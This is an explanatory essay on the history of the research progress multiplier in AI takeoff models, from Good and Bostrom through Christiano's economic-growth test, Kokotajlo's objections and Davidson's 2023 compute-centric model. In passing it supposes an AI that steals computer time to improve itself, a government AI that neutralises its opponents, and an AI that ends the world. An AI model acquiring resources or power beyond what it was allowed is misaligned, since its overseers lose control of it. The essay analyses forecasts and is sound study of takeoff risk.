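# Where the research progress multiplier in AI takeoff models came from

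## Good and Bostrom on machines that speed up their own improvement, 1965 to 2014

Forecasters use the research progress multiplier to describe how much AI speeds up AI research. It is the speed of research progress with AI help divided by the speed without it. If a laboratory and its AI systems do in one week what the same researchers would have needed five weeks to do unaided, the multiplier is 5. A multiplier of 1 means that AI makes no difference. The scenario *AI 2027* named and formally defined the ratio in 2025, but the reasoning behind it is much older.

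The research progress multiplier matters most in models of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from weaker or roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Authors choose different start and end points, so "takeoff" can cover a few days or several decades. If AI speeds up the research that makes AI better, progress during takeoff leads to faster progress, and the multiplier measures how much the AI contributes.

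AI systems can improve through software progress (better algorithms and data) or hardware progress (more or better chips). A laboratory can start using a better training method within days, while a new chip factory takes years to build. An AI that speeds up software research may therefore have a large multiplier on software progress but hardly any effect on the supply of chips.

### Good's argument

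In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could then design better ones still, and Good wrote that the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". People would have to invent only the first ultraintelligent machine. Good expected such machines to design all the later ones, and he declined to guess on what principles.

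Good (1959) had already imagined people using a good enough machine to design a better one, with an "explosion" to follow, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about AI, traces the idea of an intelligence explosion to that text.

Good's argument describes a feedback loop in which each machine designs a better one, but it gives no rate of improvement. Suppose the first machine beats its human designers by some amount, the second improves on the first by half that amount, the third improves on the second by a quarter of it, and so on. Every machine designs a better machine, as Good's premises require, yet the total improvement never exceeds twice the first step. The premises also don't settle whether a generation takes a week or a century. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build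 an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but that estimate covers only when the explosion would start. The argument has no unit of improvement either, since "surpass" only ranks machines. Finally, Good compared a machine's ability with a clever person's, while a research progress multiplier compares the pace of research with machines to the pace without them.

### Yudkowsky's question about returns

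By 2013 the rate was still missing. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, quoted Good's paragraph and remarked that many people had since questioned his "unquestionably". Yudkowsky focused on the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much more thinking an AI gains when it uses its thinking to get better at thinking. He cited the philosopher David Chalmers, whose "proportionality thesis" holds that a given increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The shrinking steps in the example above violate that thesis, so they never add up to an explosion.

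Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, to show how much depends on the size of the return. Physicists describe a chain reaction by its multiplication factor, k, the average number of new neutrons that result from one neutron. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. The Chicago reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough on their own to bring k to 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

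In Yudkowsky's analogy, an AI with logarithmic returns on its own work fizzles out. With a k slightly above 1, AI gradually raises the growth of the world economy, a view he attributed roughly to the economist Robin Hanson. In the explosive case, an AI reinvests its gains at once by rewriting its own software or by buying or stealing time on existing computers, without waiting for new chip factories. This is again the difference between software and hardware progress, and the chip factories correspond to the delayed neutrons.

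The metaphorical k compares one round of improvement with the round before, whereas the research progress multiplier compares research with AI and research without it at the same moment. A laboratory could have a multiplier of 5 while each round of improvement produced a smaller gain than the last. Yudkowsky gave no value for k, and his evidence was mixed. Exponentially more computing power had produced only linear rating gains for a given chess program, but human evolution did not seem to have needed exponentially more selection for each substantial gain in cognition. He left the growth curve as an open problem.

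### Bostrom's equation and the crossover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the loop into an equation in chapter 4 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

dI/dt = O/R

Here, I is the system's intelligence and dI/dt is how fast it rises. O is optimization power, the effort put into making the system more intelligent. (Yudkowsky had used the same phrase to mean the ability to steer the future towards preferred outcomes.) R is recalcitrance, how strongly the system resists that effort.

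Everything depends on how O and R change as I grows. Take a system that starts at an intelligence of 1 and at first gains one unit a year, with constant recalcitrance:

| Effort | Equation | After 6 months | After 9 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | dI/dt = 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
| Proportional to I | dI/dt = I | 1.65 | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Proportional to I² | dI/dt = I² | 2 | 4 | infinite |

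In the first row, a team of constant size facing constant difficulty produces a straight line. If the system does the work itself, and works better in proportion to its intelligence, growth is exponential and every doubling takes about 8.3 months. In the last row, each doubling takes half as long as the one before (six months, then three, then six weeks). These intervals add up to one year, so the curve reaches infinity after one year, at a point mathematicians call a singularity.

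In *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, Ben Hoffman derives the same singularity from different assumptions. He keeps effort proportional to I and lets recalcitrance fall as 1/I, so each gain makes the next one easier. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to I, it cancels the growing effort, and I grows linearly again.

Bostrom expected people to supply nearly all of the effort at the start of takeoff. After a point he called the crossover, further improvement would be "mainly driven by the system's own actions". He measured takeoff in calendar time, from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. Katja Grace (2014), summarising the chapter for a reading group in *Superintelligence 6*, wrote that a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff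 likely because human-level AI would attract money and talent, the AI would later add its own work, and recalcitrance would probably not rise much in the meantime.

Grace did not think the argument held. She considered its most controversial step to be the claim that a high ratio of effort to recalcitrance before the crossover would either produce explosive growth or mean that the crossover was close. She also looked for evidence that more funding speeds up progress. She compared government funding for renewable energy since the 1970s with measures of progress in those technologies and found surprisingly little relation. This is a single case, though she chose it before she knew the result.

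Bostrom did work one example through to a date. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to a review of the book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, contains the key sentence: the growth path "has a positive singularity at t = 18 months". The date is easy to check with the falling recalcitrance that Hoffman describes. Before takeoff, a constant outside effort c doubles the system's capacity every T months. For constant effort to produce regular doublings, recalcitrance must fall as 1/I, which gives dI/dt = cI and a doubling time T of (ln 2)/c. Now add the system's own effort, in the same units as its intelligence:

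dI/dt = (c + I) × I

The crossover comes when I equals c. I then reaches infinity in (ln 2)/c months, which is T again. A system that doubled every 18 months under human effort alone therefore reaches its singularity 18 months after the crossover. Its first doubling after the crossover takes about seven and a half months, and it passes a thousand times its crossover capacity less than a day before the singularity.

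The arithmetic works only if recalcitrance falls, because strictly constant recalcitrance would give exponential growth and no singularity. Bostrom then warned that "constant" recalcitrance would stop holding near the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner. He presumably meant that the decline would not last.

### The multiplier implied by the equation

Bostrom did not use a research progress multiplier. One can reconstruct it from his equation, however, by asking how fast the same system would improve if the AI stopped helping. Let outsiders contribute effort c and the system contribute effort s. With the AI's help the speed is (c + s)/R, and without it c/R. Recalcitrance is the same in both cases, since the system is at the same level, and it cancels:

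multiplier = (c + s)/c

At the crossover, s equals c, and the multiplier is 2. On the 18-month path, it reaches 3 after seven and a half months, nearly 5 after a year, and about 26 after 17 months.

These figures rest on two assumptions. One is that AI effort and human effort add up, as if the AI were more researchers of the same kind. The writer Kevin Kelly, whose objection Grace mentions, held that faster thinking would not speed up progress much, because slower processes would soon limit it. If he is right, doubling the effort at the crossover does not double the speed of progress.

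The formula also assumes that outside effort is the same whether or not the AI exists, but Bostrom expected human-level AI to attract new investment. Suppose this investment doubles outside effort from c to 2c. At the crossover, the system also contributes 2c, so the total is 4c. The multiplier is still 2 if the baseline is the enlarged outside effort, but it is 4 if the baseline is the effort people would have made had the AI never existed.

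Grace came close to calculating a multiplier in an example she used to illustrate the crossover. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they save 0.05% of their time, and the company makes its next improvements 1.0005 times as fast. The example shows how weak a feedback loop can be even when a company uses its own product. But this ratio compares Google's speed with its speed just before the improvement. It would presumably be a good deal larger if the baseline were a Google whose employees had no search engine.

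### Recalcitrance and the missing scale

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, accepted Bostrom's equation but disputed his conclusion. He wrote effort as αI + β, where αI is the system's own contribution and β is that of outsiders such as a team of researchers. With constant recalcitrance, this gives exponential growth. If recalcitrance instead rises linearly with intelligence, the speed of improvement levels off and growth becomes linear, with no explosion. Benthall takes this case seriously because a system may make the easy discoveries first and then have to search longer for each of the rest.

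He was wrong to add that Bostrom does not mention that recalcitrance could rise. Grace's summary of the chapter describes diminishing returns from better diet and drugs, and eventually from whole brain emulations, which are a form of machine intelligence. He and Bostrom disagree about when recalcitrance starts to rise on the AI path, and neither had data on that.

Benthall's case also shows that a high multiplier doesn't mean improvement is speeding up. Suppose effort is 1 + I, where I is the machine's intelligence and outsiders supply the 1, and recalcitrance is also 1 + I. Improvement then runs at a constant speed, but the multiplier rises with intelligence, reaching 10 when I is 9. At that point research goes ten times as fast as people could manage alone, but no faster than at the start, because people alone would have slowed to a tenth of their original pace.

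Benthall then argued that recalcitrance is high for one central skill, prediction. An AI that works only on itself cannot exceed perfect accuracy in its calculations or the speed its hardware allows, and it has no intelligent way to choose its starting assumptions. To improve further, it needs better chips and data from outside. This result is weaker than his title suggests, because the limits may be far above human ability and AI companies regularly buy chips and data. Benthall himself said the argument was not decisive.

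His other complaint was that Bostrom gives no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance. Neil Lawrence (2016), in *machine learning futures 6*, also remarked that the book does not define intelligence, though he conceded that he might not have a definition either. Davis had objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a one-dimensional quantity with a well-defined value. MIRI replied that Bostrom himself calls the single dimension a simplification and his equations "intended for illustration only". On this reading, Bostrom's point was just that feedback accelerates progress more when the AI does most of the work. That is a fair defence of the chapter's qualitative claim, but it also means that nobody should take the 18 months as a forecast.

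Bostrom never chose a scale for measuring intelligence, and the shapes of the three growth curves depend on that choice. An exponential curve becomes a straight line when the logarithm of intelligence is plotted instead, so the same progress can accelerate on one scale and not on another. The multiplier avoids this problem because, at any given level of intelligence, changing the scale changes the speed with AI and the speed without it by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. It can be stated in weeks, as in the example of five weeks' work done in one, without measuring the work in units of intelligence, though someone still has to estimate how long the researchers would have taken alone.

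## Christiano's measure of takeoff by economic growth, and the objections to it, 2017 to 2021

In two blog posts, *Hyperbolic growth* (October 2017) and *Takeoff speeds* (February 2018), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, measured takeoff by its effect on world output. World output is the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. Economists already estimate it, and a takeoff could change it dramatically. Using this measure, Christiano could describe a slow or fast takeoff without first defining intelligence.

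A quantity grows hyperbolically when its growth rate rises as it gets bigger, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Bostrom's equation produces this kind of growth when effort is proportional to I². World output has followed a roughly similar pattern over the very long run. It doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, while the earliest doublings must have taken millennia. Christiano regarded powerful AI as another, faster step in this acceleration.

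### The doubling test

Christiano expected a slow takeoff, which he defined as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year doubling. In a fast takeoff, annual growth might instead jump from 3% to 3,000% without a period of growth around 30%.

The term "slow" is slightly misleading. Christiano thought a slow takeoff meant AI would affect the world more and sooner, because weaker systems would transform the economy before superintelligence arrived. His slow takeoff could also be over in a few years, whereas Bostrom's takes decades or centuries.

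Suppose that four successive doublings take 24, 8, 2 and 1 years:

| Doubling time | Average growth per year | Previous doubling time divided by this one | Output at the end (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 years | 2.9% | – | 2 |
| 8 years | 9.1% | 3 | 4 |
| 2 years | 41% | 4 | 8 |
| 1 year | 100% | 2 | 16 |

This is a slow takeoff because output more than doubles in the four years before the one-year doubling begins. The step from eight years to two also just meets the parallel condition. Without the two-year doubling, the one-year doubling would come straight after the eight-year one. The ratio would then be 8, output would grow by only 41% in the preceding four years, and the takeoff would be fast.

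The test therefore concerns how sharply growth speeds up, and a curve can pass it even if it reaches infinity in finite time. If growth is proportional to the square of output, as in Bostrom's example, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If growth is proportional to the cube, each doubling takes a quarter as long, which just passes.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) compared estimates of world output going back to before 10,000 BC and found only two apparent cases of a ratio above 4 between successive doubling times. In the first, output doubled in the 6,000 years up to 4,000 BC, around the beginning of farming, and had probably never doubled in as few as 24,000 years before that, though the records are sparse. In the second, it doubled again in 1,000 years, a ratio of 6. The Industrial Revolution did not qualify because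 growth sped up too gradually. Christiano was thus predicting, in effect, that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution more than the start of farming, though he expected it to go 10 to 100 times faster.

The historical case for hyperbolic growth is less secure. Slate Star Codex's *1960*, a 2019 essay that credits Christiano with most of its good ideas, describes how doubling times stopped shrinking around that year. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel found that a model of long-run growth may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if one of its key parameters is estimated from more recent data. Both points weaken the idea that the world was already heading for an acceleration, but the doubling test is still usable because comparing two doublings doesn't depend on the long-run trend.

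### Research acceleration as a matter of degree

Christiano's main argument was that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. He expected the worse one to bring growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. In *Takeoff speeds* he applied this to the feedback loop Good had described.

Christiano agreed that people can use powerful AI to develop better AI, and that this will lead to runaway growth, but he denied that it implies a sudden jump. He argued that before there is AI that "radically accelerates AI development", there should be AI that accelerates it significantly, and before that, AI that accelerates it slightly. Scott Alexander quotes this passage in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

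Good had reasoned about a machine that either surpasses every human designer or does not. Christiano assumed that every AI system, even a mediocre one, has some effect on the speed of research. A research progress multiplier needs this assumption to be useful before AI can do research alone, because without it the multiplier could not take values such as 1.1 or 1.5 on the way to 10. However, Christiano did not put numbers on "slightly", "significantly" or "radically", or specify a baseline.

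Yudkowsky answered with his reactor analogy. A reactor with a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 is almost identical in design to one with a factor of 1.001, but behaves very differently. He granted that mediocre self-improvement would come before great self-improvement, but perhaps only a month or an hour before.

Alexander found the analogy confusing, since nothing in AI corresponds to the neutrons that a reactor loses. He suggested thinking of research as produced by human and AI labour together. As AI improves, each breakthrough takes fewer human hours, and once it takes only 0.001 hours, removing the last human makes little difference. Yudkowsky could object that any AI able to do two-thirds of groundbreaking research could do all of it. Alexander disagreed, because interns already do much of the work in some laboratories but depend on a brilliant professor for the rest.

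Alexander's picture makes a gradual rise in the multiplier plausible, but it doesn't show how long the rise takes. Christiano's argument implies that the multiplier reaches smaller values before larger ones, but it could pass through 1.1, 2 and 10 over a decade or over a weekend. The timing depends on how quickly each improvement in AI leads to the next, and neither side had measurements of that.

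### Cotra's tenfold acceleration

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), used a multiplier to define "transformative AI" in a draft report on when it might arrive. She meant software that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast, assuming people use it wherever it is profitable. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* puts this at about 20% to 30% growth a year. Output would then double in roughly 2.6 to 3.8 years, so Cotra's threshold is close to Christiano's four-year doubling.

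Like the research progress multiplier, Cotra's ratio compares two rates, but both are rates of economic growth. The baseline is roughly today's growth, which already includes the benefits of existing software. An AI that made research ten times as fast would not necessarily make the economy grow ten times as fast. Cotra's definition is also partly hypothetical because it assumes profitable use, so software could qualify even if regulators or slow-moving companies kept it from affecting the statistics.

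### Kokotajlo's case against output

Daniel Kokotajlo, the corresponding author of the AI Impacts study and later a co-author of *AI 2027*, thought that forecasters relied too much on economic growth. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he argued that the decisive moment is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI would cause both this loss and faster economic growth, but the two might result from different advances and follow them after different delays.

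Speeding up the whole economy may require AI cheaper than human workers, new products, and factories to make them. A political faction might need only one very capable AI, even if it cost a million dollars a day. Superpowers in a cold war might keep their best AI research off the market altogether. Kokotajlo also imagined AI tools speeding up research and development so much that researchers would build several better tools before the first one raised economic growth. At least one of the better tools would be capable of causing a point of no return. In that case the research progress multiplier would rise well before output did.

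Kokotajlo's historical precedent was European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output only really accelerated around 1850. He warned against relying heavily on this analogy. It does show that power can shift long before economic statistics reflect the change, although 1700 looks like a point of no return only in hindsight.

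He then described two scenarios in which he thought Christiano's test gives the wrong answer. In the first, AI research visibly accelerates and everyone is alarmed, but new products take years to spread. By the time they do, far more powerful AI exists, and growth goes from 3% to 300% a year without stopping at 30%. The test classifies this takeoff as fast, although people had plenty of warning. In the second, a government builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon neutralises its opponents but is too expensive to transform the economy. Output therefore still doubles in four years before it doubles in one, and the takeoff counts as slow even though the point of no return passed quickly.

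Kokotajlo proposed judging takeoff by conditions before the point of no return, such as whether smaller failures give warning, whether many projects are competing and whether the public is alarmed. These conditions are closer to what he cared about, but he admitted that his definition has no precise criteria, and it does not produce a number to track from year to year. Forecasters can settle Christiano's test with data, and Alexander reported that users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a slow takeoff a 69% chance.

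There is also an arithmetical problem with the test. A reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a later post about the definition, treats AI as a perfect substitute for people, so that world output is simply human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, world output first doubles within a year when AI goes from equalling human output to producing three times as much. The same calculation works for other growth rates, with human output held constant:

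| Growth of AI output | AI output, relative to human output, when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of world output in the four years before |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 100% | 98% |
| 4 times a year | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times a year | 12.5% | 12.5% |

AI output grows at a steady rate in every row, but only the first row comes close to a slow takeoff, and human output would also have to grow a little for it to qualify. A takeoff can therefore count as fast on Christiano's test whether AI improves abruptly or improves smoothly from a small share of the economy.

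### The 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on *Takeoff speeds* and then argued with Christiano in an online chat, published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on its usual trend until AI abruptly ended the world. He blamed regulation for much of the lag in output. He said scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and most of the remaining time went on getting permission to sell it, so faster design would add little to output. He was happy to predict that no four-year doubling of output would come before a one-year doubling, if an AI consuming the solar system counted as a one-year doubling.

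Christiano replied that AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots and semiconductors, and that probably not every jurisdiction would refuse to build them. But he came to see that the dispute over regulation made their views hard to test against each other. If rules keep useful AI off the market, revenue could be low whether AI is weak or very powerful.

Christiano also described the effect of AI in terms of research rather than output. He said that an AI system would eventually make people and AI together twice as good at advancing AI further. This is equivalent to a research progress multiplier of 2, though he did not use the term. Yudkowsky asked whether a narrow AI that helped lay out a computer chip would qualify if the new chip let researchers write a paper in one month instead of two. Christiano said it would if the entire field moved twice as fast as a result. When Yudkowsky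 asked about journal editors who worked no faster, Christiano explained that he meant the gain in overall output after all practical bottlenecks.

By that answer, an AI that writes code ten times as fast does not give a multiplier of 10 if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments. The answer left the multiplier's baseline unclear. Christiano said that AI might double the speed of all AI research again after another six months, and then again after three. The second doubling brings the multiplier to 4 against the original researchers, but only 2 against researchers who already have the first system.

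Christiano expected AI to overtake people at research when it was contributing about as fast as they were. This is Bostrom's crossover, where the multiplier is 2. Christiano asked why AI should overtake people only once it could double its capability in ten seconds, instead of when its doubling time was about a year. But he conceded that a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI for AI research, and then one day began to. In that case, a multiplier measured from actual practice would stay near 1 until that day and then jump.

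Yudkowsky's more basic objection was that nobody could measure the speed of AI research: "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" Christiano suggested several measures, including how fast the computation needed for a given task falls and how fast the quality of results improves at fixed spending. For the board game Go, he would have used the annual gain in Elo, a rating based on wins and losses. Yudkowsky thought the computation measure would be interesting but not obviously relevant to anything important. He doubted that Elo still measured the same thing far above human level, and Christiano agreed that it was very problematic there. Christiano suspected that the hard part was combining many tasks into one measure that people care about.

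Even a good measure of a single ability may not show when AI will transform society. Alexander imagined an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a minor journal, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. Christiano was willing to make predictions about jobs, revenue or any existing benchmark, and he asked Yudkowsky to name something better if those were the wrong measures, but Yudkowsky did not.

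Economists already measured output, but it depended on prices, regulation and the speed of construction as well as on AI. Forecasters still needed a measure closer to what AI systems could do, and in 2023 Tom Davidson built his model of takeoff around one.

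## Davidson's 2023 report and the ratio of research output with and without AI

In 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a report on how long takeoff would last. In section 2 of the full text, *Takeoff speeds report*, he defined a ratio similar to the research progress multiplier.

Davidson began with cognitive output, which he defined as progress per unit of time in software research and in other mental work, such as mathematics, strategy and persuasion. He measured it in remote-worker equivalents. If people and AIs together make as much software progress in a month as 1,000 remote human workers would make without AI, their cognitive output is 1,000 remote-worker equivalents.

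AI's "value add" is what people and AI produce together divided by what people would produce without AI. If 500 people with AI do the work of 1,000, the value add is 2, or 2X in Davidson's notation. He proposed measuring takeoff as the time from a value add of 2X to one of 10X. Later in the report, he called the same quantity AI's "multiplier" on human cognitive output. Comparing totals avoids having to say how much of the joint output comes from AI alone, which he saw no good way to do because people and AIs complement each other.

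The baseline excludes only AI developed after 2020, because people already used older systems in their work. Christiano's 2021 remarks had left it unclear whether a second doubling of research speed brings the ratio to 4 or back to 2. With Davidson's fixed date, the ratio is 4. The definition also helps separate AI's contribution from the effect of the investment it attracts. In his model, if new investment doubles human effort and AI doubles what that effort achieves, the total is four times as large. On the natural reading of the definition, AI's value add is still 2X, because the comparison removes the AI but keeps the extra people.

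Value add is broader than a research progress multiplier because it covers all cognitive work. In the model, Davidson calculated it from the people and computers that produce goods and services, not from those doing AI research. Value add also counts workers, and progress does not rise in proportion to their number because researchers duplicate work and some steps must wait for others. Davidson roughly guessed that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2^(2/3), or about 1.6. A laboratory with a value add of 2X would then advance about 1.6 times as fast as without AI, and one with 10X about 4.6 times as fast.

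Value add was secondary to the report's headline measure, the number of years from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" meant that companies could automate a task profitably and within a year. Davidson weighted each task by what people earned from it in 2020. He preferred such measures to economic growth partly because, as Kokotajlo had argued, growth may lag behind what AI can do. But he warned that they risked being "made-up concepts derived from a growth model but not grounded in reality".

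### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the report, treated takeoff as a distance to cross at a changing speed. He measured the distance in effective compute:

effective compute = software × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Here, computation means the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI, and software means how efficiently algorithms use those operations compared with the algorithms of 2020. If a new algorithm halves the computation needed for a given result, software doubles, which has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Since the three factors multiply, their growth rates add.

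Davidson's best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, training an AI able to perform all cognitive tasks would take 10^36 operations, and training one able to perform 20% of them would take 10^32. That is a gap of four orders of magnitude, though he thought anything from one to eight plausible. In his simplest calculation, if only human investment drove progress, effective compute would grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, and crossing the gap would take eight years.

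The Full Takeoff Model adds the feedback loop. As training runs grow, AI can take over more research tasks. This speeds up work on algorithms and chips, which makes the next training run larger. AI also raises economic output, which provides more money for chips. In *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, Epoch AI reports that it coded the model, ran the simulations and built takeoffspeeds.com, a website where visitors can enter their own assumptions.

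### What automating a share of research adds

If AI takes over half of all research tasks, the researchers move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as many people. The AIs must at least match that increase on their own tasks, or they would not have replaced anyone. Total research input therefore at least doubles. More generally, if AI automates a share x of tasks, research input grows by a factor of at least 1/(1−x).

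AIs can do much more than keep up, because laboratories can run so many of them. The extra work helps less and less, however, since the human tasks hold up the rest. How much less depends on a parameter, ρ, which describes how well more work on one task makes up for too little on another. With unlimited AI labour the gain is 1/(1−x) raised to the power 1 + 1/(−ρ). Davidson guessed that ρ is −0.5, which makes the power 3:

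| Share of tasks automated | Minimum gain, 1/(1−x) | Maximum gain, 1/(1−x)³ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 |
| 90% | 10 | 1,000 |

Davidson worked out the formula for economic output and then applied the same reasoning to research. The upper limit on the gain from AI is sensitive to his guess for ρ. At 50% automation, the limit would be 4 if ρ were −1, and 32 if ρ were −0.25. Approaching the limit also takes an enormous amount of AI labour. With half the tasks automated and 100 times as much AI labour as human labour, the gain is about 6.6.

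The formula also connects Davidson's two measures of takeoff. Research input doubles between 21% and 50% automation and reaches ten times its original level between 54% and 90%. If value add follows the same formula, a takeoff timed from 2X to 10X would begin at or after 20% automation and end before full automation.

In an accompanying post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guessed that automating 20% of AI research tasks would make progress about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40% about 1.8 times as fast. These estimates are research progress multipliers, though he didn't call them that. Both are near the bottom of the range that the formula allows, which runs from 1.7 to 4.6 at 40%.

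Neither people nor AI can do some of the research tasks in the model. Chip research needs laboratory equipment, and software research needs computing power for experiments. Christiano had wanted to take this kind of bottleneck into account when he spoke of AI doubling the speed of research. Davidson guessed that unlimited AI labour without additional equipment would speed up hardware research by a factor of about 100.

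### Diminishing returns and the fading boost

Progress does not keep rising in proportion to research input, because researchers make the easier discoveries first. Davidson described this with a parameter r, the returns to research, which also appears in the models behind *AI 2027*. Each time cumulative research input (all the research done so far) doubles, software doubles r times.

He had little evidence for r. Between 2012 and 2020, the computation needed to match the image classifier AlexNet halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew at a rate of 52% a year. A rough estimate based on the number of authors in computer vision put the growth of research input at 20%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives about 2.5. Davidson halved this to 1.25, following Cotra, who thought researchers got unusually good feedback on image recognition. In the simulations he let r vary from 0.8 to 5.

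With r at 1.25 and cumulative input growing at 25% a year, software grows at 1.25 × 25%, or about 31%, and doubles every 2.2 years. (These are continuous rates, so 31% compounds to about 37% over a full year.)

Laboratories could double their annual research input overnight by putting AI to work, but they cannot double all past research overnight. In the model, the growth rate of software equals r times annual input divided by cumulative input. Suppose annual input has long been growing at 25%, doubles once, and then goes on growing at 25% from its new level:

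| Years after the doubling | Growth rate of software | Relative to the rate without the boost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | 2.00 |
| 1 | 51% | 1.64 |
| 2 | 45% | 1.44 |
| 5 | 36% | 1.17 |
| 10 | 33% | 1.04 |

The boost fades because faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner, but it leaves a permanent gain. Cumulative input eventually becomes twice what it would have been, and software becomes 2^1.25, or about 2.4, times as good.

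Whether the multiplier also fades depends on the baseline. Compared with a world that never had the boost, the ratio of growth rates falls from 2 to 1.04 in ten years. But if AI supplied the boost and then stopped helping at any point in the table, annual input and the growth rate would both halve. Measured that way, the multiplier is still 2 after ten years, even though software is growing barely faster than before AI arrived.

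Growth keeps accelerating only if the AI contribution keeps rising. Better software can raise it, because the same chips can then run more AI researchers. Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When cumulative research doubles, software becomes 2.4 times as good, so the chips can run 2.4 times as many AI researchers. The next doubling of cumulative research requires twice as much work, so it takes only about 84% as long. Davidson called this a software singularity. It requires r to be above 1. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Davidson had turned Yudkowsky's question about returns on cognitive reinvestment into a question about the value of r, though his range for r included values both above and below 1.

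Davidson also roughly estimated how quickly software would double once AI could do all the research. If 20,000 people need two years to double software today, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. He assumed that by then it would take 100 times as many, or four million. But laboratories might be able to run 100 million AI researchers, each as productive as a person. Dividing the four million researcher-years among them gives about two weeks, though Davidson wrote about a month. He cautioned that waiting for experiments could become the bottleneck at such speeds.

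### How much faster takeoff became

To isolate the effect of automation, Davidson reran several scenarios without it. The baseline is in effect a world where the AIs exist but nobody puts them to work. The table gives the years from 20% to 100% of tasks in the general economy:

| Scenario | With AI automation | Without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines, best guess | 3.7 | 16.5 | 4.5 |
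| Medium timelines, best guess | 5.0 | 14.0 | 2.8 |
| Long timelines, best guess | 15.7 | 63.6 | 4.1 |
| Medium timelines, aggressive | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Medium timelines, conservative | 27.0 | 46.5 | 1.7 |

These results, together with similar ones for research tasks, led Davidson to conclude that automation speeds up the crossing by a factor of about 2.5. This figure is an average over the whole takeoff, and it includes the effect of extra spending on chips as well as faster research.

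The average speedup can be low even when AI ends up doing everything, because most of the time passes early on, while AI is still adding little. Suppose the automated share x rises evenly across the gap from 20% to 100%, and progress always runs at 1/(1−x) times its unaided speed. Crossing the gap then takes 40% of the unaided time, so the average speedup is exactly 2.5 times, although the speed goes to infinity at the end.

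Davidson and Epoch also ran 10,000 simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. In the summary dated June 2023, the median takeoff lasts 2.9 years, and 80% of the results fall between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The median date for automating all cognitive tasks is 2043. The website's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives slightly different medians, 3.6 years and 2045. For research tasks alone, the summary's median is 4.3 years. This takeoff is longer because AI may be able to automate research before the rest of the economy, so the measured period starts earlier.

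### Davidson's debts

Davidson thanked the researcher Carl Shulman "especially for introducing many of the core ideas" but did not list those ideas. He was more specific about what he took from Cotra's 2020 draft report, known as Bio Anchors, which used comparisons with animal brains and evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. He used her estimates and her way of combining algorithms, chips and spending. Cotra had assumed that algorithms and chips would improve at steady exponential rates, but in Davidson's model their progress depends on research effort, and AI supplies a growing part of that effort.

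The equations for automation come from growth economics, including work by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Davidson thought his version was perhaps closest to one by Robin Hanson. He also presented the model as one possible way to put numbers on Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

Davidson defined value add without citing an earlier source. The measure resembles the doubling that Christiano described in 2021, and Christiano was among the many people Davidson thanked for feedback. Christiano may have influenced the definition, but Davidson did not say so.

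### A reviewer's objections

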